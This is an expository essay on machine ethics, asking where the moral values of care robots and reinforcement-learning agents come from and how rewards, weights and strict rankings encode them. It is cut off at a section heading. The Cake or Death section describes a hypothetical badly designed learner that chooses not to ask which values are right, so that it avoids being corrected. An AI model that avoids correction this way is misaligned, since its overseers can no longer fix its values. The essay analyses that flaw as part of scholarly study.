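# Eliciting and formalising moral values for machine agents: where the values come from

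## Machine ethics, values, norms and reasons

Machine ethics studies how to make the decisions of artificial agents morally acceptable. An artificial agent here is any robot or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The field overlaps with value alignment, the effort to make machines behave in line with human values. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, suggest that the two differ mainly in their relation to moral philosophy, because machine ethics more often aims to build agents that follow a particular moral theory.

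A typical problem for the field is how a robot should respond when a patient refuses medicine. The robotics site Robohub presented its readers with the case of Annie, an elderly woman who lives at home with an advanced robot that looks after her. One of its tasks is to remind her to take her prescribed medicine, and one day she refuses to take it. The robot could accept the refusal, remind her again or tell a nurse. Its duty of care conflicts with her right to privacy and autonomy. The trade site AZoRobotics reported that the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson had programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to balance the risks of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy.

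The robot can work out from its sensors and Annie's medical records how late the dose is and what missing it is likely to do to her, but no measurement can determine how much her refusal should count against that risk. To decide that, the robot needs moral content: values, rules, reasons or example judgements that it treats as settling what is right.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

Machines differ in how much they do with moral content. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted them as follows.

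- An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations in its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm warns pilots who fly too near the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
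- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the main example.

A pill dispenser that beeps at eight o'clock is at most an implicit ethical agent. A robot that weighs Annie's refusal against the danger of a missed dose is an explicit one. Moor recommended that the field aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents were too ambitious a goal for the time being and implicit ones not ambitious enough.

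Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. An example from Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, illustrates this. A machine watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar from the video and offers insulin at a fixed threshold. The inference is hard, but the ethical part is one unambiguous rule, so Cave and colleagues say the machine reasons ethically only to an insignificant degree. A robot that must work out from examples when a patient's health outweighs her autonomy has a hard ethical problem to solve. They also distinguish the capacity for ethical reasoning from ethical alignment, which means behaving in an ethically acceptable way. A cash machine can be aligned without reasoning about ethics, and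 a machine that reasons skilfully from bad principles will behave badly.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish explicit agents from full moral agents differently from Moor. In their account, a full moral agent can decide its own criteria for right and wrong, whereas an explicit agent considers right and wrong but cannot decide the criteria. The developer or deployer is therefore responsible for making sure that the agent's reasoning is ethical. Annie's robot checks each option against some criteria and picks one, and the criteria are an input to that procedure. If it learned them from a thousand decisions by nurses, somebody chose the nurses and judged their decisions worth copying.

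### Value, norm, reason and preference

People's answers about what Annie's robot should do will mix several things that everyday speech calls "values". Strictly, a value is something people consider good or important that can bear on many decisions, such as health, autonomy or privacy in this case. A norm is a rule that requires, permits or forbids something in given circumstances, such as "tell the nurse when she has missed two doses in a row". A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. If missing this dose would raise Annie's risk of a stroke, that fact counts in favour of reminding her. A preference is a person's ranking of options, whether or not the person has moral grounds for it. Annie may rank silence above another reminder because she wants to run her own life, or because she is watching television.

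A designer who values both health and autonomy still has to decide what the robot should do in a particular case. The norm about two missed doses settles that, but it also requires the robot to call the nurse over two missed vitamin tablets. Reasons fit the particular case better, but somebody has to find the relevant facts each time.

The word "reason" also has two meanings, which can mislead anyone who tries to learn reasons from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. Its example is a corrupt finance minister who taxes sugar because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company motivates her but gives her, as minister, no normative reason for the tax. Similarly, a nurse who skips a reminder may be respecting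 the patient or trying to get home on time, and the record of the skipped reminder is the same either way.

A preference can matter morally without being a moral judgement. Moor imagines a robot competent to decide what someone should have for her next meal, and says she would probably still prefer, justifiably, to decide for herself. Annie's wish to be left alone can likewise be a reason to leave her alone, though other reasons may defeat it.

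Knoks and Slavkovik think that writers on AI overuse the word "value", and they propose to define it more precisely with a distinction from philosophy. Values belong with evaluative terms such as "good", "bad" and "better", which come in degrees and allow for a neutral middle. Norms use deontic terms such as "right", "wrong", "required" and "forbidden", which concern what an agent must or may do and do not come in degrees. It is therefore fairly natural to represent how good an outcome is with a number, but awkward to represent an obligation that way.

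### Considerations and verdicts

A single reason contributes to a verdict but does not determine it. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with a standard example in which you can either keep your promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. The overall verdict is that you must save the child. The promise still counts in favour of dinner, even though the child's danger outweighs it, and it explains why you feel you should apologise to your friend afterwards. If a care robot stores only the verdict "call the nurse", it loses the information that Annie objected, which an honest explanation to her would have to include.

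Explanations differ at the two levels. It is right to save the child because otherwise she will die. To explain why her death counts as a reason, a utilitarian will point to bad consequences and a follower of Kant to respect for human dignity. People with opposed theories can therefore agree on what counts in Annie's case, and even on the verdict, while disagreeing about why it counts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives a standard rule for combining considerations, under which an option is permissible exactly when no alternative has stronger reasons in its favour, and required when it is the only permissible option. Suppose, for illustration, that saving a child from a burning building weighs 100 units and keeping a promise to meet a friend at a café weighs 25. Then you are required to save the child. Circumstances can change these weights, so the promise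 may count for nothing if somebody forced it out of you.

The set of alternatives can also matter, as a puzzle from the philosopher Frances Kamm shows. Saving the child will now burn you severely, and you have a third option of standing by and watching. Standing by seems permissible when rescue is the only alternative, because it spares you the burns. It seems impermissible when you could keep your promise instead, because going to the café also spares you the burns. If the reason for standing by had one fixed weight, that weight would have to be both at least 100 and below 25. Some philosophers conclude that a reason can weigh more against one alternative than against another. A machine that assigns each option one permanent number cannot reproduce these judgements.

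### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Dennis and Fisher describe the usual ways of getting moral content into a machine. Top-down approaches take an ethical theory from philosophy and apply it to the decision the machine faces. Bottom-up approaches learn ethical behaviour from data. Hybrid approaches learn some of the information a theory requires, such as how good or bad the possible outcomes are, and then apply the theory.

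A top-down designer might give Annie's robot the principle that it must accept a competent adult's refusal unless her life is in danger. A bottom-up designer would train the robot on records of what nurses did when patients refused. A hybrid robot might follow the principle "choose the action with the best expected outcome" and learn from patients how bad it is to miss a dose or get an unwanted reminder.

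Dennis and Fisher find top-down systems generally easier to verify, because computer scientists have long experience in proving properties of programs that use explicit symbols. The guarantees available for a purely bottom-up system are probabilistic and depend on strong assumptions. But the designer of a top-down system must specify in advance what "competent" and "in danger" mean.

### What people accept and what is right

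Designers who learn from people obtain descriptive information about what those people value, choose or approve of. A normative claim concerns what is right or what someone ought to do. *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) provides descriptive evidence on a case very close to Annie's. Its 524 participants, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, each read one of eight versions of a story about a patient who refuses medication. The carer was a human or a robot, stressed either the gains from taking the medicine or the losses from going without it, and either accepted the refusal or put the patient's health first. Participants found it more morally acceptable to respect the patient's autonomy, but they rated the carer who did so as less competent and less trustworthy, though warmer.

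Designers could therefore cite this experiment for opposite designs, depending on whether they wanted people to approve of the robot or to trust it. The sample is also a weak guide to public opinion, even in the two countries, because the researchers recruited through social networks and acquaintances. A better sample would fix that problem, but it would still only describe what people accept. Philosophers have argued since David Hume over whether anything follows from that about what the robot ought to do.

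### States, actions, reward and policy

Knoks and Slavkovik observe that much recent work on moral agents uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A state describes how things stand, and each action the agent can take in a state leads to possible next states with certain probabilities. The reward function gives each such step a positive or negative number. A policy assigns an action to every state, and training aims to find the optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward.

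A toy version of Annie's case needs only three states. In *due*, she has refused the dose but can still take it. The other two, *taken* and *missed*, end the episode. Suppose that each reminder succeeds half the time and that otherwise she refuses again. The designer sets rewards of +4 for a dose taken, −4 for a dose missed, and −1 for each reminder, because reminders intrude on her.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
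|---|---|---|---|
| due | remind | taken (probability ½) | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| due | remind | due (probability ½) | −1 |
| due | leave her alone | missed | −4 |

Leaving Annie alone gives a total of −4. If the robot keeps reminding her, she takes the pill after two reminders on average, so the expected total is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, and reminding is the optimal policy. If the designer raises the penalty for each reminder from 1 to 5, while Annie, her pills and her chances stay the same, the expected total for reminding falls to 4 − 2 × 5 = −6, and the optimal policy is to leave her alone.

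The list of states also has moral content. With the lower penalty, the robot will keep reminding her as long as she refuses, because *due* is the same state after the tenth refusal as after the first. A designer who thinks a third refusal should stop the reminders has to include the number of refusals in the state and make the reward depend on it. Knoks and Slavkovik worry more generally that a single reward treats harms, promises and other reasons as quantities that one can always add up, even though they differ in kind.

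### Which values, in what form, by what authority

The −1 for a reminder is open to two separate objections. Annie's daughter might object to the choice of values, because the number counts the nuisance but ignores privacy, even though a robot that tells the nurse about missed doses is also reporting on her mother's life. A philosopher might object to using a number at all, arguing that a competent adult's refusal forbids further pressure and does not merely increase the penalty for it. This second objection is about how the robot represents moral values, and it could continue even after everyone had agreed on which values to include.

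Annie might accept the values and the number but still ask what gave the manufacturer the authority to set that number. Cave and colleagues observe that people disagree about what is ethically acceptable, but that societies still reach compromises through courts, votes, mediation and public consultation, which people respect as legitimate. A manufacturer's private guess, even a good one, has not gone through any such procedure. As a first approximation, Cave and colleagues call a machine ethically aligned if its behaviour adequately preserves, and ideally furthers, the interests and values of the relevant stakeholders. They leave open who the stakeholders are, and what counts as adequate when their values conflict.

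## How existing systems receive their moral content in advance

The designers of real systems usually set numbers like the −1 for reminding Annie before the machine makes its first decision. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a home service robot that Van Dang and colleagues built around the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under these laws, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. Van Dang's robot scores each possible action from −5 to 5 under each law, adds the three scores and performs the action with the highest total. When somebody orders food, the robot looks up the person's health in a stored table and scores the order accordingly.

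Asimov put his laws in strict order, so that no amount of obedience can justify harm. Adding up the scores for each law removes that order. Suppose serving a meal scores −2 for harm and +5 for obedience, while refusing scores +2 and −5. Serving totals 3 and refusing totals −3, so the robot serves the meal and does the harm. The designers therefore supplied both the laws and a rule for trading them against each other, and that rule can reverse what the laws require.

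Other designers supplied moral content in other forms. Winfield and colleagues built a small mobile robot that simulates the outcome of each action and rates the danger to a human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Dennis and colleagues ranked an aircraft's rules against damaging itself and against hitting hardware, people or manned aircraft, and gave these rules priority over the legal Rules of the Air. Roselló-Marín and colleagues wanted a chatbot to show respect while surveying people during a computer game, so they penalised it for asking questions when the player was busy. Respect in this system therefore means not interrupting. A few researchers do not specify the values. Lindner and colleagues, for example, assume that some function gives every action and fact a utility (a number for how good or bad it is), but do not say how to set these utilities.

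Systems that learn from examples also depend on someone's prior judgement. A biomedical ethicist prepared the training cases for MedEthEx, an adviser for healthcare workers, by identifying the most ethical action in each case and estimating how strongly every available action satisfied or violated each of several duties. The program then learned how the duties relate to one another. Nahian and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish good behaviour from bad using *Goofus and Gallant*, an educational comic strip for children. The strip's creators had already decided which behaviour was good and which was bad, giving one kind to each of its two characters.

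### How common the practice is

Zhong and colleagues sort the field's work by source, decision and evaluation. The source is whatever guides the system's judgements, such as Kant's categorical imperative, the British Highway Code or survey answers from the public. A decision method uses the source to make a choice, and an evaluation assesses the result. In the papers they cover, which they do not present as exhaustive, the choice of source seems to strongly influence the method. About 70% of the work based on rules or consequences uses a top-down method, while about 80% of the work based on datasets or examples uses a bottom-up one.

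Nearly half of the top-down papers contain no evaluation. Zhong and colleagues suspect the main reason is that researchers had not built enough of the system to test it. When researchers do evaluate a system, they generally compare it with the source of its moral content. Dennis and colleagues, for instance, used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, on a version of Winfield's robot. They proved that the robot chooses an action that it expects will end with the human falling into a hole only if it expects the same result from every alternative. This is a strong guarantee about the robot's reasoning, but it would hold even if the robot ought to have considered something else, such as whether the person wanted to be stopped.

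Zhong and colleagues say the field's main open questions include what it means to be ethical and who should decide this. They class both as questions about the source of moral values. Their survey excludes metaethics, the study of the origins and foundations of ethical principles, because normative and descriptive ethics are closer to the work that researchers in the field do. That limit is reasonable for a technical survey, but it also indicates how seldom the builders of these systems ask what makes a source correct. Knoks and Slavkovik describe the same habit in research on norms for groups of interacting agents, where researchers typically start with norms they stipulate to be moral and call an agent's behaviour moral if it complies.

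Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) provide the best evidence on how often researchers don't state where their values come from, in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They searched seven databases, got 605 hits, and kept the publications from before 4 January 2024 that were relevant to both subjects. They give the final number as 62 papers in their introduction but 48 in their account of the selection. Their tables cite about 50 different works, so 48 is probably closer to the correct number.

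Most of the researchers Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed try to produce ethical behaviour by changing either the reward function or the policy. Most do not state which ethical theory they follow, so the reviewers had to infer it. They classed a paper as deontological (concerned with duties and rules) if it encoded rules or norms, and as consequentialist (concerned with outcomes) if it mentioned no such rules. Some of the "consequentialist" papers may therefore be by researchers who never chose a theory.

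Vishwanath and colleagues also asked whose ethics each agent has to follow. They could place 14 works in five groups.

| Whose ethics the agent follows | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Designer, developer or researcher | 4 |
| Human expert or demonstrator | 3 |
| Human–machine team | 3 |
| User of the algorithm | 2 |
| Cooperating human | 2 |

Vishwanath and colleagues report that most of the algorithms in their review come with no explicit statement of who decides right and wrong. Where this isn't stated, the decision was presumably made by whoever wrote the reward function or picked the training examples. In two of the papers, an agent had to learn a "vegan" version of the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the researchers deemed it unethical to eat the ghosts. That rule has no moral importance, but the same method would work with a rule about patients. Vishwanath and colleagues warn against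 "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods that grow out of their developers' own moral sensitivities. They ask researchers to report their ethical assumptions, because others who extend the work may otherwise pass them on without realising it.

### Cake or Death

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) proposed an agent that learns what is right while it acts, and so might seem to need no moral content in advance. They objected to rule-based systems because a programmer has to write every ethical rule beforehand, whereas their agent starts out uncertain about ethics and can gather information. One of their two demonstrations was Cake or Death, a problem by Stuart Armstrong.

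Abel and colleagues model an agent that does not know whether it is ethical to bake cakes for people or to kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. The agent can bake one cake, kill three people, or first ask a companion which is ethical. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else, including asking, earns 0. They treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state of its environment. Here, the agent cannot see which ethical view is true.

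| Policy | Reward if baking is ethical | Reward if killing is ethical | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 |

Asking has the highest expected value, and Abel and colleagues call this behaviour sensible. But if nobody were there to ask, the agent would kill, because killing has an expected value of 1.5 and baking only 0.5. If baking is the ethical option with probability *p*, baking is worth *p* and killing is worth 3(1 − *p*), so without anyone to ask, the agent would kill whenever *p* was below ¾, even if it strongly suspected that killing was wrong.

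This happens partly because killing three people by mistake earns a reward of 0, the same as baking a cake by mistake. If the designers had set the reward for a mistaken killing at −10, killing at once would have an expected reward of ½ × 3 − ½ × 10 = −3.5, and an agent without a companion would bake. In choosing 0 rather than −10, the designers made a moral judgement about how bad it is to risk a terrible wrong before the agent learned anything.

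The companion has to be very reliable too. Suppose the companion is right with probability *q*, whichever answer is true. After hearing "cake", the agent gives probability *q* to baking being ethical. If *q* is 0.7, baking is worth 0.7 and killing is worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the agent kills three people even though the companion answered "cake". Abel and colleagues exclude such cases by stipulating that the answer removes all ambiguity.

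Abel and colleagues also stipulate that there is a single "true" ethical utility function, which the companion knows. This prevents a problem described in Armstrong's online post *Cake, or death!* A badly designed learner, split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death, judges its future actions by those present values, so a cake is worth 0.5 to it and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks which is right, it is equally likely to end up producing either, so asking is worth ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1. Killing at once is worth 1.5, so the learner prefers not to ask. Abel and colleagues instead treat the true function as a fixed fact about the environment. The agent can then change its beliefs about the function without changing its objective, so it gains nothing by remaining ignorant.

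The remedy works, but it requires a moral fact that the agent can discover and a person whose answers are evidence of it. Armstrong points out a similar gap in his own formula, which includes the probability that a given utility function is correct but leaves the definition of "correct" to whatever system of value learning the designer is using.

Knoks and Slavkovik see some merit in the postulated function because it provides a standard for calling the agent's actions right or wrong. They also note that, in one of the two possible states, this standard makes killing three people the morally best action. Nothing in the mathematics counts against that. Most people would say that the designers should never have included killing among the candidate actions, but the designers would have to bring that judgement to the problem themselves.

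In the other demonstration, Burning Room, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. It can ask its owner whether she values the object or the robot more. The reward for losing the robot is −20 if she values the robot more and −5 if she does not. Her answer thus selects one of two numbers the designers had already set. She also gives only her preference, which Abel and colleagues treat as settling the ethical question.

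Abel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the question to the companion as an abstraction, and expect methods that learn from demonstrations, human feedback or language to replace it. Such methods would still need a range of candidate utility functions and a model of how people's behaviour depends on the true one. Abel and colleagues also list as an open problem who should teach these agents and what to do when teachers disagree. They suggest that one person could take full responsibility for an agent, or the agent could maximise some combination of everyone's preferences.

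### Reasons for supplying the values

One common reason for starting from given values is the division of labour between disciplines. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues report on a 2016 seminar of philosophers, computer scientists and others. They describe the challenge for philosophers as formalising ethics so that a machine can use it, and the key challenge for engineers as implementing moral reasoning, more than choosing the theory. This division is sensible, since knowing how to build a robot arm doesn't give someone special insight into when a patient's refusal should prevail.

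Philosophers have no finished moral theory to build into machines. Fisher and colleagues say that no complete formalisation of common-sense morality exists, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, ask why anyone should build artificial moral agents while people disagree about ethical theory. They suggest treating ethics as a continuous process of improvement. Value alignment researchers more often rely on human consensus than on a theory, but Vishwanath and Slavkovik point out that someone must then decide which groups to include and when to update the values.

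Medicine comes closest to having ready-made moral content. Its widely used principles are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Zhong and colleagues think such established principles may explain why machine ethics has more work on medicine than on most other domains. But the principles do not specify how much each one counts in a particular case, so MedEthEx also needed an ethicist's answers. Translating a theory into code also takes moral understanding. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, warn that computer scientists who do not consult a philosopher may implement a faulty interpretation. A plausible example is Van Dang's adding up of scores for Asimov's laws, which Asimov had ranked in strict order.

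The philosopher Kai Spiekermann told the seminar that a complete moral theory may be unnecessary, since people do not have a fully specified moral code either. They agree on clear cases, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering, and argue about the rest. This weakens the objection that engineers must wait for philosophers to finish. But it does not favour a fixed list of values, because he thinks moral agency lies largely in the ability to reason and to justify one's choices. Designs in which a human moral judge corrects the machine's reasons are closer to his suggestion, although they assume the judge is competent.

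A stronger argument for supplying moral values in advance is that it makes research tractable. If researchers had to settle the foundations of ethics first, they would never run an experiment. Winfield and colleagues assumed that people should not fall into holes, so they could study whether a robot would predict and prevent a fall. When they added a second person in danger, the robot faced a dilemma, which they could observe because everything else was simple. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that moral dilemmas are rare in many kinds of work and that people largely agree about ordinary conduct. They conclude that disagreement about ethics matters less in practice if designers limit machines to mundane decisions.

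This justifies many experiments, but it depends on recognising in advance which decisions will be mundane. Reminding someone to take a pill seems mundane until she refuses. Simplification can also remove the moral question altogether. Vishwanath and colleagues found many test cases in which an agent moves around a grid and must avoid forbidden squares, and they often found it hard to see these as specifically about ethics. An agent that avoids the squares has shown that it can obey a constraint, which is useful to know but doesn't settle who should decide which squares are forbidden.

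Another advantage of supplied values is that someone other than the programmer can inspect and approve them. A hospital ethics committee could read and sign two pages of rules for Annie's robot, but it could not usefully sign the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Such review would help address Fisher and colleagues' concern that a manufacturer may impose one culture's morality on another. They want experts from several disciplines and a well-informed public to scrutinise these designs.

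A committee's approval is only as informative as the specification it reviews. Van Dang's system had no such committee, but one might have approved the three laws without seeing the scores. Even a full specification can be wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a formal proof that a system behaves well assumes that a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. Approval can be evidence that a specification is acceptable to the people who approved it, but not that it is correct, and a committee may fail to foresee how stored norms will apply to a new case.

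### Systems with swappable values

A designer can respond to all of these difficulties by making the values replaceable. Slightly under 10% of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed offer a configurable framework, in which whoever applies the system chooses the ethical theory. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein describe a system that optimises the completion of its task while following an ethical framework. Zhong and colleagues report that the frameworks in this work include one based on duties and another that permits only actions that a human moral exemplar would take.

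The defence of such systems is that they are useful wherever the values come from, just as a spreadsheet is useful even though people sometimes enter the wrong figures. One care home could give its robots a strict rule about refusals and another a lenient one, and either could change the rule after a complaint without rebuilding the robots. Philosophers could run the same robot under two moral theories and see where its behaviour differs. Many of the leading logical formalisms can also express several competing moral theories and do not by themselves determine the resulting judgements, according to Fisher and colleagues.

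A good mechanism does have value of its own, as the defence says, but a mechanism that accepts replaceable values still accepts only values of a certain form. Fisher and colleagues cite a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon that shows how much this can exclude. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue him, someone would have to shut down the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait.

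Suppose a machine decides by adding up everyone's losses, and its owner may enter any finite numbers. She assigns a loss of 1,000,000 to Jones's hour of pain and a loss of 1 to each viewer who misses fifteen minutes of the match. The machine will leave Jones in pain if more than a million people are watching. A higher number for Jones only raises the audience size at which this happens. If she sets the viewers' loss at 0, the machine will rescue him, but it will also count interrupting the match for no reason as no loss at all. She may believe that the interruption is a real loss and that no number of such losses could justify leaving Jones in pain. No pair of finite numbers expresses that belief for audiences of every size. A design that ranks rewards in strict order could express it, but Knoks and Slavkovik object that such a ranking keeps the relative importance of moral considerations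 the same in every situation.

A designer who is unsure which of two moral theories is right could multiply the reward from each by her credence (her degree of belief in the theory) and add the results. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021) explains that this is straightforward if the theories share a scale, but that it is often unclear how to create one. Suppose she has a credence of 90% in a theory that gives a lie −1 and 10% in one that gives it −1,000. The total is −0.9 − 100 = −100.9, almost all of it from the theory she thinks is probably false. The gap between −1 and −1,000 may reflect a real difference in how bad lying is under each theory, or only a difference in their units, and the sum is the same either way.

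A designer might try to fit more theories into a system that compares outcomes by redescribing the theories' demands as outcomes. Breaking a promise, for example, could count as a bad consequence in itself. Participants in the seminar concluded that this approach has limits. If designers may treat any feature of the context as a consequence, they can redescribe every theory this way, but the result does little to help encode the theory for a machine.

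Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a more flexible format, summarised by Fisher and colleagues. It represents a moral theory by stating which properties of the options matter in each context, and which sets of properties are better than others. These properties can include an option's relation to its context, such as whether it complies with a norm that applies there. The format covers a large class of theories, including many that do not judge actions only by their consequences. For Annie's robot, somebody would have to state when her refusal matters, and whether an option that respects the refusal but misses the dose is better than one that overrides the refusal but avoids missing the dose.

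## Representing values as rewards, weights and rankings

The toy reward function for Annie's robot put everything into one number. The designer can instead write separate reward functions for health and autonomy, so that each step earns a vector, a list with one number per value. With health listed first, a dose taken earns (4, 0), a missed dose earns (−4, 0) and a reminder earns (0, −1). A robot that reminds Annie until she takes the pill needs two reminders on average, so its expected total is (4, −2). If it leaves her alone, the total is (−4, 0).

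These vectors do not settle what the robot should do, because reminding is better for Annie's health and worse for her autonomy. Designers often settle it with a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Here R₁ to Rₙ are the rewards for the *n* values, and each weight *w* is a positive number that sets how much one unit of its reward counts. With both weights at 1, reminding her totals 2 and leaving her alone totals −4, as in the single-number version. Reminding her is the better policy as long as the weight on autonomy is less than four times the weight on health.

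*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward vectors because they make such trade-offs explicit. Reward vectors also separate how far an action promotes a value from how much weight a person gives that value, and people can disagree about either. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the first a value grounding and model the second, a person's value system, as a set of weights. Annie and her daughter might agree on how much a call to the nurse would reduce privacy, and still weight privacy differently.

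Some researchers fit weights to people's choices or learn groundings from behaviour, but programmers commonly set the rewards by hand and then tune them, according to *ME: Modelling Ethical Values for Value Alignment* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2025).

### Weighted sums and strict rankings

A designer who thinks that health always comes before privacy may prefer a strict ranking, also called a lexicographic ordering after the order of words in a dictionary. The robot compares its options on the top value first and looks at the next value only if they tie. Suppose Annie has missed a dose and the robot has three options. The weighted sum in the table counts health twice as much as privacy.

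| Option | Health | Privacy | Weighted sum | Place under a strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the nurse | 6 | −5 | 2 × 6 − 5 = 7 | 1st |
| Remind Annie in private | 5 | 0 | 2 × 5 + 0 = 10 | 2nd |
| Remind Annie in front of a visitor | 5 | −2 | 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 | 3rd |

Under the weighted sum, the robot reminds Annie in private. Under the strict ranking, it tells the nurse, because that option scores 6 on health and both kinds of reminder score 5. The ranking uses privacy only to break ties on health, such as the one between the two reminders.

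A large enough weight on health would have produced the same choice as the ranking. If that weight is *w*, telling the nurse scores higher than a private reminder when 6*w* − 5 > 5*w*, which is true for any weight above 5. If telling the nurse improved the health score by only 0.01 more than a private reminder would, the weight would have to exceed 500.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Guaranteeing Alignment with Multiple Values*, proved that for any strict ranking of values, some set of positive weights reproduces it, as long as the environment has finitely many states and actions. With two values, they take each policy that falls short on the top value and divide its gain on the lower value by its loss on the top one. If the top value's weight is above the largest of these ratios, the loss outweighs the gain for every such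 policy. With more values, the designer first combines the lower ones into a single reward, then repeats the step with the top one.

This is compatible with Scanlon's case of Jones in the transmitter room, where no finite numbers worked for audiences of every size. A finite environment has a largest possible audience, so some finite weight on Jones's pain is large enough to outweigh that audience's enjoyment. But the designer has to know the maximum audience size and recalculate the weight if that maximum grows. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues avoid converting the ranking into weights by using algorithms that learn under the ranking directly, maximising the first reward and then the second as far as the first allows.

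Neither a weighted sum nor a strict ranking can select certain compromises. Suppose three care plans for Annie score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on health and autonomy. Her family might well want the third. Its weighted sum is 4(w₁ + w₂), while the better of the other two scores at least 5(w₁ + w₂), so the compromise loses whatever the weights. It also loses under a strict ranking, because one of the extreme plans scores 10 on whichever value comes first. Tossing a coin between the extreme plans would average (5, 5), but Annie would still live under one of them. A designer who wants the compromise could require a minimum score of 3 on each value. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* includes such minimum thresholds among the tools that reward vectors make available.

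### Guaranteeing that a moral value comes first

The ranking and the weights are of little use if the agent's ordinary task can outweigh them. In *Instilling Moral Value Alignment by Means of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to guarantee that it cannot. In their method, the designer starts with an individual reward for the agent's own task and a moral value. They define a moral value as a set of norms together with a function that rates actions from −1 (strongly demotes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). They include the ratings because norms alone cannot represent supererogatory actions, which are good to do but not obligatory.

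The moral reward then has two parts. Each violation of a norm costs 1, and each praiseworthy action earns its rating. A blameworthy action that no norm forbids earns 0, so the agent has no moral incentive to avoid it. The agent learns from the sum

individual reward + *w* × (norm penalties + praise).

A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as any policy could. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues proved that in every finite environment with at least one ethical policy, some weight *w* makes every optimal policy ethical. Among the ethical policies, the optimal ones also do best at the agent's own task. Their algorithm finds the value that *w* must exceed.

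The theorem assumes that an ethical policy exists, so it leaves out conflicts between obeying norms and earning the most praise, which are the cases where people most disagree about what to do. Suppose an agent could perform two praiseworthy rescues, each rated 1, only by breaking one norm. No policy could then both obey the norm and collect the most praise. The moral reward for the rescues would be 2 − 1 = 1 after subtracting the penalty for breaking the norm, so an agent that maximised it would break the norm.

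They tested the method on the public civility game. Two agents travel to their destinations each day, and one finds rubbish blocking its way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that. A norm forbids hitting the other agent, and using the bin earns a moral reward of 1. Three policies are each optimal for some weight. Their total rewards are small because the agent discounts later rewards.

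| Policy | Individual total | Moral total | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | *w* up to 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | *w* from 5.2 to 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | *w* above 7 |

The last threshold comes from comparing the two policies that obey the norm. Always using the bin lowers the agent's individual reward by 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 and raises its moral reward by 0.12, so the threshold is 0.84 ÷ 0.12 = 7. When the researchers set the weight to 7.1, the agent learned to take the rubbish to the bin.

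The researchers decided that civility takes priority over speed, and the algorithm calculated a weight that enforces their decision. The threshold of 7 doesn't measure how much civility matters. If the designer doubled all the individual rewards, the threshold would double to 14, but civility would be no more important.

### Several values in order

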